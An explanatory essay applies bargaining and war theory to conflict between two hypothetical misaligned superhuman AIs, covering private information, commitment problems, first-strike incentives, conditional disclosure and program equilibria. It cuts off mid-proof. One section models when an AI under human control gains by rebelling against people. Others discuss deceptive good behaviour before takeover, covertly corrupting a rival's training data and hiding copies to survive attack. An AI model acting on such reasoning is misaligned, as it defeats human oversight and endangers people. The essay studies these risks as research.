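*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a similar result in a variant where one AI cares about people. Two misaligned systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, would probably lose an all-out war against Elara-3, which is aligned with the United States. But Elara-3 is as risk-averse as the humans it represents and also minds the deaths a war would cause, so it accepts 25 percent of space and leaves the other two with 75 percent. The scenario is fiction, but it follows the same reasoning as the arithmetic, in which the side that dreads a war more can expect a worse deal.

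A misaligned AI's attitude to risk is hard to predict. One that mainly wanted to keep itself running would get most of what it wanted from a small share, so it should be cautious. But suppose A cared only about a single enormous calculation that needed 70 percent of all available matter. Half the universe would be no more useful to it than nothing, so it would gamble on war. Fearon thought risk-seeking leaders were rare, with Hitler a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. This is weaker evidence about A and B, because their goals come from training rather than political careers.

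### Prizes that cannot be divided

The simple model also assumes that A and B can divide the prize as finely as they like. If they both want something that only one of them can have, every possible division may be worse than war for one side.

Fearon accepted that rivals could fight over something they can't divide, but he doubted that this explained many wars, because they can usually take turns or compensate the side that goes without. If A and B both want the only factory that makes a certain chip, they could use it in alternate weeks, or A could keep it and give B some extra power stations. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but Fearon noted that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. A and B have no public to offend, so they should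 find such arrangements easier than kings did.

They could also draw lots. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have shared out construction contracts this way to avoid wars. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning the factory in a war that would destroy a fifth of its value, fighting is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Any lottery that gives A between a 48 and a 68 percent chance is better for both than war, so there is still a bargaining range, but it is a range of odds instead of shares.

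Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that rivals in general have a deal they both prefer to war. They can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the war's large losses. This works even if the prize is indivisible or the rivals are risk-seeking, two cases in which Fearon had thought there might be no acceptable deal.

The difficulty is making the loser accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. A war can settle a dispute by leaving the loser unable to continue, but after a coin toss the loser still has all its weapons and may well decide that fighting now is better than getting nothing. So when a prize can't be divided, the underlying problem is getting the loser to keep its promise.

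### Why rational agents might still fight

Even if a better deal almost always exists, A and B might not reach it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), which builds on Fearon, gives the most complete list of reasons why AIs might fail to do so. The list covers agents that maximise expected utility, and fights that are costly, meaning that all sides would have preferred some other outcome. It has three main causes.

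| Cause | How it could start a war between A and B |
|---|---|
| Private information | A offers B 20 percent because it thinks B is weak. B knows that it is strong and fights. |
| Inability to commit | A expects B to overtake it by July, and B has no way to promise that it won't exploit this. |
| Miscoordination | A commits to accepting no less than 60 percent and B to no less than 50, before either learns of the other's commitment. |

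Their argument that the list omits nothing important starts with two AIs that have no secrets from each other. If they can also make binding conditional promises and draw lots together, then any efficient outcome that gives each AI more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own plan. So if every equilibrium involves fighting, the AIs must be unable to make such promises, or must face an indivisible prize with no way to draw lots, or must have secrets that they can't or won't reveal.

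Even if a peaceful equilibrium exists, the two rivals may fail to reach it. Two drivers heading for each other both know that a crash is the worst outcome, but if each is confident enough that the other will swerve, neither does. Intelligence alone does not solve this, because A has to guess what B will do while B is guessing about A. Clifton and colleagues note that being better at keeping promises would not solve it either, and could make it worse because rash commitments would be harder to undo.

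The remaining cases are less plausible. A and B might both settle into a bad equilibrium even though they know of a better one. Powell thought this a weak explanation of war without a reason why they would choose the bad one. Or B might refuse to cooperate because it suspects that A punishes anyone who does. The list does not show how likely any of these failures is, and more than one could occur at once. For example, A might overestimate its chances and also fear that B will soon be stronger.

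### When fighting is not costly to the fighter

All of this assumes that both sides dislike the damage. An AI would have no reason to make a deal if it wanted B to fail as much as possible, whatever the harm to itself, or if it would rather keep punishing B forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. Clifton and colleagues think these extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions could still make a deal harder to reach.

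In the earlier example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. If A also counts every loss to B as a gain to itself, at half weight, B's war costs are worth 0.075 to A, and A values beating B more. The smallest share A will accept rises from 50 percent to about 58 percent. If both AIs gave the other's losses full weight, the range of deals both would accept would vanish, because anything one gained from a deal would be exactly as bad for the other.

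Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Their definition includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. They describe several ways training might produce spite.

Training could reward spite by selecting for relative scores. Suppose two AIs play a game, and the developers keep whichever scores higher. If an AI plays normally, it gets 10 points and its rival gets 11. If it gives up 2 points to reduce the rival's score by 5, it wins by 8 to 6. Over many rounds, this selection favours AIs that harm their rivals even when doing so lowers their own scores. A reputation for spite can also be useful, because others give in to an opponent that seems not to mind being harmed in a fight.

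An AI might also copy spite from people. Unconditional malice is rare in humans, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal, and people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Training may also fail to remove an excessive tendency to punish. If a group of AIs cooperates because each threatens to retaliate forever, none of them has to carry out the threat during training, so training doesn't correct the threat for being too harsh.

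These are hypotheses about training rather than observations of spiteful AIs, but they suggest some precautions that take fairly little effort, such as selecting AIs on their absolute scores and removing vindictive examples from the training data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that these precautions would work on an AI that ends up misaligned anyway, because the precautions would have to change motives that survive into its final goals. They could also backfire on an AI that shares human values, because rivals that expect less spite from it may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect that effect to be small, partly because the rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is.

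## What the rivals cannot know about each other

Even two AIs that have no spite and reason perfectly can end up in a war if each has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. By April, A may have a fair idea of how many data centres B runs, because they use a lot of electricity. A will find it much harder to tell how good B's weapon designs are, or how many flaws B has found in A's software.

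### Gambling on a weak opponent

Suppose B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would beat a weak B 80 percent of the time and a strong B 50 percent of the time. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 5 percent of the prize. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses it, they fight.

If B is weak, it expects 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 from a war, so it will accept 0.15. If B is strong, it expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and will refuse anything less. A therefore has two offers worth considering, 0.15 and 0.45.

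| A's offer to B | What A gets if B is weak | What A gets if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45, after a war |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If A thinks B is strong with probability *q*, the low offer is worth 0.85 − 0.4*q* to A on average, and the high offer is always worth 0.55. The low offer is better whenever *q* is below 75 percent. When *q* is 50 percent, the low offer is worth 0.65, so A makes it, and war follows half the time, even though no other offer would do better given what A knows.

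Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general formula for the threshold. It is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' war costs. Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If war cost each side 0.15, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If it cost each side only 0.001, the threshold would be over 99 percent, and A would gamble unless it was almost certain B was strong. So if a war on Earth wastes only a tiny part of a cosmic prize, private information becomes much more dangerous.

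A and B can have this problem even if they agree about who would win, because, as Fearon pointed out, A may be unsure how much B minds fighting. Suppose both know that A would win 60 percent of the time and that fighting itself would make A worse off by 0.05, but A doesn't know whether it would make B worse off by 0.05 or 0.25. B will accept no less than 0.35 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. If A thinks the first case is less than two-thirds likely, it does best by offering 0.15, which risks war. This kind of uncertainty could be common between misaligned AIs, since each may have goals that nobody intended and that its rival has never seen.

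### Why B cannot simply say that it is strong

A weak B would claim to be strong, because A would raise its offer from 0.15 to 0.45 if it believed the claim. A strong B would make the same claim, so A learns nothing from hearing it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. As Fearon recounts, German leaders already expected some bluster from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect on them.

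The low offer is useful only if A is prepared to fight when B refuses it. If B expects A to follow a refusal with a better offer, even a weak B will refuse, and A will end up giving B 0.45 whether B is weak or strong.

Actions can be more convincing than words if a weak B would be unwilling to take them. Destroying some of its own property would not help B much. To stop a weak B from imitating it, a strong B would have to destroy property worth more than 0.3 of the prize, the difference between the two offers, and it would do better by going to war. Fearon argued that states instead tend to do things that create a real risk of war, such as mobilising troops, because a strong state is less afraid of that risk. B might make a limited attack on A's power supply, which could persuade A to offer more but could also start the war that both want to avoid.

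### Would superintelligences know who would win?

Some writers on AI cooperation think sufficiently rational AIs would never fight. They argue that two AIs go to war only if they disagree about the likely result, which means at least one is wrong. Superintelligences would notice this, work out the true odds together and divide the resources accordingly. If they couldn't agree on the odds, they could run a simulated war, or fight a real one over 1 percent of the territory, and commit in advance to accepting the result.

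*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) proves a formal version of the claim that optimism on both sides can't lead two rational rivals to choose war. In its example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet on having the higher one. Either can call off the bet. If neither does, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins.

If Alice and Bob both reason carefully, they will never play. Suppose each plans to play only with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose, so she should refuse to play with it, and so should Bob. Once neither plays with less than a 5, the same reasoning rules out the 5. Two 6s tie, and both players would lose the fee, so they should refuse with a 6 too. Similarly, if B is willing to fight, A should take this as evidence that B is stronger than it seemed.

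The proof requires that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that either side can always get a settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar objected to the second condition because it lets one side impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight. The decisive difference between the bet and the war seems to me to be that Bob can't force Alice to bet, but a strong B can refuse 0.15 and attack. A can be sure of peace only by offering 0.45, and it may prefer to offer less and risk war.

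The optimistic argument also assumes that the AIs can share what they know, but revealing an advantage can destroy it. Suppose A has secretly found a flaw in B's software that raises A's chance of winning a war from 60 to 90 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A now wants at least 0.8 of the prize, but B doesn't know about the flaw and will concede at most 0.7. If B believed A had this advantage, it would concede nearly everything, but it has no reason to believe A without proof. If A proves it by showing B the flaw, B will patch it, and A's chance of winning will fall back to 60 percent. Even hinting at the flaw would lead B to look for it.

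A simulated war doesn't avoid this problem, because an accurate simulation needs both sides' secrets. A small real war might not avoid it either, because A would have to use B's flaw to win, and B could then patch it before the larger war.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if the Russians had known all this. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan of attack could have made the plan useless.

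### Voluntary disclosure

Some facts keep their value when a rival learns them. If B has more factories than A thought, showing them to A doesn't make them less useful. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that secrecy about such facts can collapse by itself. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about a product is bad.

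Suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent, and B can prove which it is. If A treats a silent B as average, at 35 percent, then a B at 40 or 50 percent will get a better deal by proving its strength. Silence now means 20 or 30 percent, so A lowers its estimate to 25, and a B at 30 percent also does better by proving its strength. Only a B at 20 percent has nothing to gain from proof, so A can infer B's strength even from its silence, a result economists call unravelling.

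Unravelling can fail if proving strength takes a lot of resources, or if A isn't sure that B can prove it, since a silent B might then be strong but unable to prove it. It can also fail if B gains nothing by proving its strength. In the screening example, a strong B gets 0.45 whether it proves its strength and accepts A's offer or stays silent and fights.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers this kind of case, in which one side learns everything and then offers the other only the minimum it would accept. Having evidence to disclose can even leave the side with private information worse off. If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be strong and B can't prove anything, A offers 0.45, which is enough for even a strong B to accept. If strong Bs can and do prove their strength, they still get 0.45, but A offers a silent B only 0.15, and B's average result falls from 0.45 to 0.39.

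Proving strength may also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give an example in which a country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't risk a sneak attack on a guess, but inspectors assessing the country's army would also learn where the weak point is. If such an attack would lower a strong B's payoff by 0.1, allowing inspection would leave B with 0.35 instead of 0.45, so B would rather stay silent and fight. If B could show its strength and hide the weak point, unravelling would work again. Showing one without the other may be difficult for an AI whose abilities, plans and vulnerabilities are mixed together in one neural network.

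### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B reveal its secrets only if A has already bound itself to a particular deal and to not exploiting what it learns. A might commit to giving B 0.47 if the inspection shows that B is strong and 0.17 if B is weak. Either way, B gets 0.02 more than it would from a war. If both types are equally likely, A gets 0.68 on average, compared with 0.65 from gambling on the low offer. A weak B can't get the larger share because it can't fake the inspection.

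Binding conditional promises make efficient deals possible between AIs without secrets. Conditional disclosure provably extends this, very generally, to AIs that have secrets. Each AI uses a program that checks the other's program, and it discloses its secrets and keeps to the deal only if the other will do the same. Otherwise it withholds its secrets and punishes the other AI.

Two such programs could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having both programs cooperate unconditionally with some small probability, using shared random numbers so that they do so together. This leaves a little room for cheating. If the probability is 1 percent, a cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

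*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), a later version of the paper, describes how AIs might do this in practice. A and B each put a copy of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what is necessary for the bargain, such as "B is strong". If either copy tries to send out anything that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The AIs don't need an outside judge, but both have to trust the box.

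Cryptography might allow B to reveal even less. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a method in which someone irrevocably commits to secret information and later proves statements about it. B could commit to an encrypted inventory of its forces and then prove that the total exceeds some number, without revealing where anything is. The proof would show only that the inventory lists that many forces, so A would still need some way to check that the inventory was true.

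The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must start with the same probabilities for every possible situation, disclosures must be impossible to fake, and each AI must be able to read the other's conditional commitments and rely on them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet. The theorem also proves only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, so the AIs could still fail to coordinate on it.

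### The limits of inspection

Disclosing some facts may take more resources than it saves. Clifton and colleagues give the example of complex AI civilisations in the far future, whose willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations of their behaviour. A and B could face a smaller version of this problem within weeks. In the screening example at 50 percent, war wastes an average of 0.05 of the prize, so the two AIs together would be worse off if they used more than that to find out whether B is strong.

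A also has to know that the copy it inspects is the system it is dealing with. B could hand over a peaceful copy while a different version controlled its weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the code an AI has shared governs its behaviour. Even a perfect copy of B's mind might not reveal all of B's weapons, since B could have a weapons factory that it had kept out of that copy's memory. A would need to inspect B's hardware and territory too, much as it would to enforce a treaty.

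Then A has to understand what it is looking at. The programs in the theorem have a few dozen lines and clear instructions. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and its goals aren't written down among them. Interpretability researchers, who study how these numbers produce behaviour, can identify many of the concepts a model uses, but as of 2026 they can't extract a complete and reliable list of goals from an unfamiliar model. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AIs trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the related objection that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

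Superintelligences would presumably be much better at interpretability than people. But A would be trying to read a mind about as capable as its own, and B might have altered itself to mislead inspectors. B could build a successor that was easier to read, but Clifton and colleagues point out that this might take time and leave B at a serious disadvantage if A spent that time on weapons. They think the problem is most likely early in a takeoff, when AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves.

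Partial progress could even make war more likely. Suppose A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be strong, so it offers 0.45 and there is no war. Now A gets an inspection tool that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. If the tool indicates that B is weak, A's estimate that B is strong falls to 73 percent, just below the threshold, and A switches to the low offer. The tool therefore raises the overall chance of war from zero to 32 percent, even though A uses the evidence correctly.

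## Shifting power and the advantage of striking first

Even if A and B could see each other's weapons, plans and goals, and agreed exactly on who would win, they might fight because one of them expected the other to break any deal later. This is a commitment problem, and Powell argued that it explains some wars better than private information does. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war once it was more certain of his aims and had learned that it would rather fight than accept his demands.

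Powell's main result is that large, rapid shifts in power can cause three kinds of war. In a preventive war, one side attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In a pre-emptive war, it attacks because striking first gives an advantage. The third kind arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. All three are commitment problems, as are the fights over indivisible prizes discussed earlier.

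### A falling chance of winning

Suppose A and B are evenly matched on 1 May, but B is improving faster. A expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50 to 20 percent by the end of the month. In a war, each would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize, which will last for a very long time.

A war in May is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to A. By June, B could expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.25 to A. A therefore does better by attacking in May. A permanent 50-50 split would be better than war for both, and B would promise one in May. But A knows that in June B could get more by force and would ask for a new deal.

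If A's chance of winning falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and war costs A *a* and B *b*, A attacks now if

*p*₁ − *a* > *p*₂ + *b*

or, rearranged, if *p*₁ − *p*₂ > *a* + *b*. The fall in A's chance has to be larger than both sides' costs combined. Here the fall is 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.1.

B could try to prevent a war by letting A have everything during May. This works only if May is a large part of what A cares about. If A discounts the future by 5 percent a year, a month of owning everything is worth about 0.4 percent of the whole prize. The same decline would have to be spread over about six years before such concessions could make up for it. If A does not discount the future and the prize lasts for billions of years, almost any decline is too fast.

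Human leaders have reasoned this way. In November 1937 Hitler told a small meeting that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945 and that he meant to act by then. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a weapon that would have changed the balance of power between them.

### Why the shift could take only weeks

Suppose B doubles its ability every week because it has more chips, while A needs two weeks. After four weeks B's ability has grown 16-fold and A's fourfold, so B is four times as strong as A. Under the simplest contest success function, A's chance of winning has fallen from 50 to 20 percent. If the doubling times were six months and a year, the same fall would take two years.

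Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives three reasons to expect such shifts between AIs and people, and they also apply between two AIs. More computing power and data make AI systems predictably better. Some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow. And self-improvement feeds on itself, as Yudkowsky described. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave the declining side little time to catch up, find allies or negotiate.

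The shift matters less if it is temporary. If both AIs soon reach the same physical limits, A would catch up, so it would only have to survive the weeks until then. But B could use those weeks to attack, or to demand a settlement that would outlast its advantage.

B could promise not to grow faster than A, but A would find it hard to check whether B was keeping the promise, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is proving theorems or designing a better version of B. A would also find it hard to punish a violation. If B broke its promise for a month before A noticed, A would already be the weaker side by four to one. A partial promise is not much safer. Goldstein points out that a compromise that allows an AI some self-improvement also allows some shift in power. Both AIs would also want to keep improving in case a third system appeared.

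*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further difficulties in the case of a United States government with powerful AI. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial once the country is much stronger. Second, the party making the promise may change, because governments replace their officials and officials change their minds. This second problem might be worse with an AI. B improves by rewriting itself or building a successor, and unless it can reliably pass the promise on, A can't be sure that a later B will honor it.

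### The advantage of striking first

Power can shift in the time it takes to make an offer, even if neither side is growing faster. Suppose striking first adds *f* to the attacker's chance of winning. A then wins with probability *p* + *f* if it strikes first and *p* − *f* if B does.

A prefers a share *x* to attacking if *x* is more than *p* + *f* − *a*. B prefers the same deal to attacking if *x* is less than *p* − *f* + *b*. A peaceful division therefore exists only if

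2*f* < *a* + *b*

The left side is A's chance of winning if it strikes first minus its chance if B does. In the earlier example, A had a 60 percent chance of winning, and war reduced A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15.

| Gain from striking first (*f*) | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B concedes to A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 5 points | 55% | 70% |
| 15 points | 65% | 60% |

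In the last row no division is safe. With a 60-40 split, A has 0.6 but could expect 0.65 from a surprise attack. If both attack at the same time, neither gets the advantage, and they end up with 0.5 and 0.25. Both would be better off with the split if each could rely on the other not to strike.

Powell explains this as another shift in power. If A makes an offer instead of attacking, it lets B attack first, and A's chance of winning drops from 75 to 45 percent. This 30-point drop is larger than the combined costs of 25.

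According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war, so preemptive wars should be uncommon. But a smaller advantage still narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. In the middle row of the table, a disagreement of 15 points about who would win is enough to rule out a deal, compared with 25 points in the first row.

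Between two AIs, the advantage of striking first should be largest early on, before both have built their defences. But even a small advantage could rule out a peaceful division if the prize is most of the reachable universe, because a war may waste only a tiny share of it. If a war would waste 1 percent, and striking first would raise either AI's chance of winning by just over half a percentage point, then under any division at least one AI would expect to gain more by attacking. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* points out that a rival may also strike first because it believes someone is about to take over the world, even if nobody could.

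### Rebelling before a rival arrives

An AI that is still under human control might also act early if it expects better AIs to follow. A misaligned AI would normally be expected to behave well until it was strong enough to be sure of winning, but if new AIs keep appearing, the longer it waits, the more competitors it will face.

In a simple model of the trade-off, an AI has a 1 percent chance of taking over from humans today, and this chance doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent. If it beats humans, it then has to fight all the other AIs, and each AI has the same chance of winning. Its overall chance of winning is therefore its chance of beating humans divided by the number of AIs.

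If there is one AI today and the number grows by half each year, the AI gains by waiting. After three years it has an 8 percent chance of beating humans, but about 3.4 AIs are competing, including itself, so its overall chance of winning is 2.4 percent. That chance keeps rising until year seven, when it is nearly 7 percent. After that, the AI is certain to beat humans and further delay only adds rivals, so it attacks.

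If the number of AIs triples each year, the AI's overall chance of success falls from 1 percent to 0.7 percent after one year and 0.3 percent after three. It does best by rebelling immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. The same is true whatever its starting chance, even one in 100,000. Surprisingly, AIs that improve slowly have the most reason to attack when they have almost no chance of winning. An AI's replacement can also count as a rival if its developers plan to change its goals in the next version.

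In the model, quick plans also do better than reliable ones. With the slower growth in competitors, a plan with a 50 percent chance of beating humans after three years has an overall chance of success of about 15 percent, twice that of waiting nearly seven years for a plan certain to beat them.

System A has a much shorter deadline. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of overpowering humans on 20 March and would have a 90 percent chance in mid-April. By April it would also have to fight B or share with it, which would halve the 90 percent to 45. So A should act in March. If its chance in March were only 40 percent, it should wait.

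Allowing deals between the AIs does not change this much. A risk-neutral AI would still rather act before more AIs arrive to claim a share. The assumption that an AI gets nothing if it never rebels is less plausible. If people would let it have even 2 percent of what it wanted, rebelling with a 1 percent chance of success would be a mistake. The model also assumes that AIs cannot slow the arrival of new ones or pool their knowledge to improve faster. Being able to do either could make waiting worthwhile again.

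If such AIs exist, a slow takeoff should come with failed rebellions, which would give people some warning and a reason to act first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a human authority that can trust an AI or shut it down. If the AI would gain from a confrontation, or even break even, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium, because the authority expects betrayal and shuts the AI down.

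### States facing a rival's superintelligence

Most recent writing on preventive war and AI is about countries. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. Delaney thinks a country that gets there alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then hold it to treaties it had already signed. Other states would have to rely on its goodwill, so they have a strong self-interested reason to go to war before it gets there.

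If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the wealth from its superintelligence and leave other states alone, its rivals would much rather accept the superintelligence than risk a nuclear war. Delaney therefore sees credible commitments as the most important remedy, and suggests lie detection for leaders, or an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. More openness about AI progress could also help, but it might alarm a rival that had not realised how far behind it was.

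A commenter on Delaney's post put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, mainly because it is hard to remove another country's ability to retaliate. Such estimates affect whether going to war makes sense. Patell and Guest note that a state may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival will get one and whether the rival would use it to destroy other countries. If the state gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. A war in which it would lose 30 percent of everything it values is then a bad choice, even if the war is certain to remove the danger.

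*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two more reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China, the two leading countries, both have nuclear weapons. RAND researchers quoted by the newsletter Import AI similarly found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

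A and B would have fewer of these protections. Neither would think that superintelligence was science fiction, and each could expect the other to grow quickly. They might have no secure nuclear forces in their first weeks. They would also have no voters or allies to punish them for breaking their word, and very few future partners whose trust they need. However, they might be able to read each other's source code and rewrite themselves, so they may eventually find ways to make promises that states cannot.

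### What could hold an attack back

A first strike might fail. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not be confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in one strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse them in the real world. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, it would work only 37 percent of the time. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons and choose its moves by tossing a coin, which even a superintelligence can't predict without the right physical measurements. The attacker also can't be sure that its opponent hasn't already hacked the attacker's systems.

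But a low chance of success does not always stop a side that expects to decline. If A's chance in May were only 37 percent, war would still be worth 0.32 to it, compared with at most 0.25 in June. Doubt about the decline is more likely to prevent war. If A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that B will pull ahead, the expected fall is 9 points, less than the combined costs of 10, so a deal can still be better for A than war.

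B could also reduce the advantage of striking first by hiding copies of itself in places A doesn't know about, so that destroying its main data centres might not eliminate it. RAND has proposed a similar approach for the United States, called AGI Rideout, which relies partly on making the country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. However, a hidden copy of B without factories or weapons could do little damage at first, so A might still gain years of safety by destroying everything else.

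Copies matter more if they can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this in a nuclear standoff. If a strike disarms the enemy with probability π, costs *I* to carry out and leads to damage *D* when it fails, it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 0.05 of the prize's value by striking, and retaliation after a failed strike would destroy as much as the whole prize is worth. If the strike works 90 percent of the time, it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 0.17 of the prize. If it works half the time, success has to be worth more than 1.1, which exceeds the whole prize. The paper argues that this kind of deterrence would not work in a race to build advanced AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and leave it no way to hit back. In a near-tie,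 it is an open question whether the loser could still retaliate.

The threat of retaliation can also solve the preventive problem, because it protects the side that is falling behind. In the May example, A attacks because it can expect no more than 0.25 later. If A had weapons that would inflict losses on B worth at least a quarter of the prize in any later war, B would be willing to concede 0.45 or more in June, and A could safely wait. Fearon cites North Korea as a small country that a far stronger enemy can't safely invade. But A's weapons would have to stay effective against a much more capable B. The damage would also have to be large compared with everything B hoped to gain, so destroying some factories on Earth might not be enough if B wanted the galaxy.

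Deterrence is also weaker against small, secret attacks. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, notes that good defences deter an attack only if the attacker has something to lose by trying. If A has almost nothing to lose by trying to corrupt B's training data, even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. B may also be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, or A's sabotage from sabotage by humans. So a declining AI might try to slow its rival down secretly before it risked an open war.

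Finally, B could compensate A with power instead of goods. Goods are useful only as long as B lets A keep them, but chips and weapons improve A's position in any later war. In the May example, B would have to keep A's chance of winning at or above 40 percent, which means keeping A at least two-thirds as strong as itself.

The third of Powell's commitment problems is that handing over power is risky for the giver. He found that small transfers need not lead to war, but a single large one can. If both sides are very patient, war destroys 10 percent of the prize, and the side making concessions sets the terms, then a jump of more than about 11 percentage points in the other side's chance of winning makes war certain. So B should deliver chips in small batches.

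Small batches would also make the arrangement easier to trust. Suppose B sends A enough chips every day to keep the two evenly matched. If B skips a day, A's chance of winning falls only to about 49 percent, and A can still fight. B would then expect about 46 percent of the prize from a war, less than the half it already has, so it gains nothing by stopping. However, A has to know how fast B is improving to work out how many chips it is owed, and B has a reason to understate its progress.

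## How two AIs could make promises binding

In the May example, A goes to war because it can't rely on B's promise to leave it half of everything in June. People can take a broken promise to court, but no court has power over A and B. But A and B are software, so before either acts, each could let the other read the instructions that will govern its behaviour.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep a treaty or break it. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs for it, with A's listed first.

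| | B keeps the treaty | B breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the treaty | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the treaty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by breaking the treaty, and the same is true of B. So both break it and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program reads the other and then chooses a move. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

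One simple program keeps the treaty if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise breaks it. If A and B both submit this program, they both keep the treaty and each get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program breaks the treaty, so A gets at most 1. A can't gain by cheating because it can cheat only by changing its program, and B's program reacts to the change before A can benefit.

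But this program checks only whether the two texts are identical. If A's version has one extra blank line, the programs don't match and both sides get 1, so A and B would have to agree on every character beforehand. Two programs that always break the treaty are also still an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the treaty, however that program is written. If it finds a proof, it keeps the treaty too. Otherwise, it breaks the treaty. As long as its logic is sound, nobody can exploit it.

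When A and B both use such programs, both programs keep the treaty, even though each must first find a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of logic can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.

Let P be the statement that both programs keep the treaty.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Each program would find it, learn that the other will keep the treaty, and so keep it too.
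2. So if P has a proof, P is true. The logic can establish this just from the text of the two programs.
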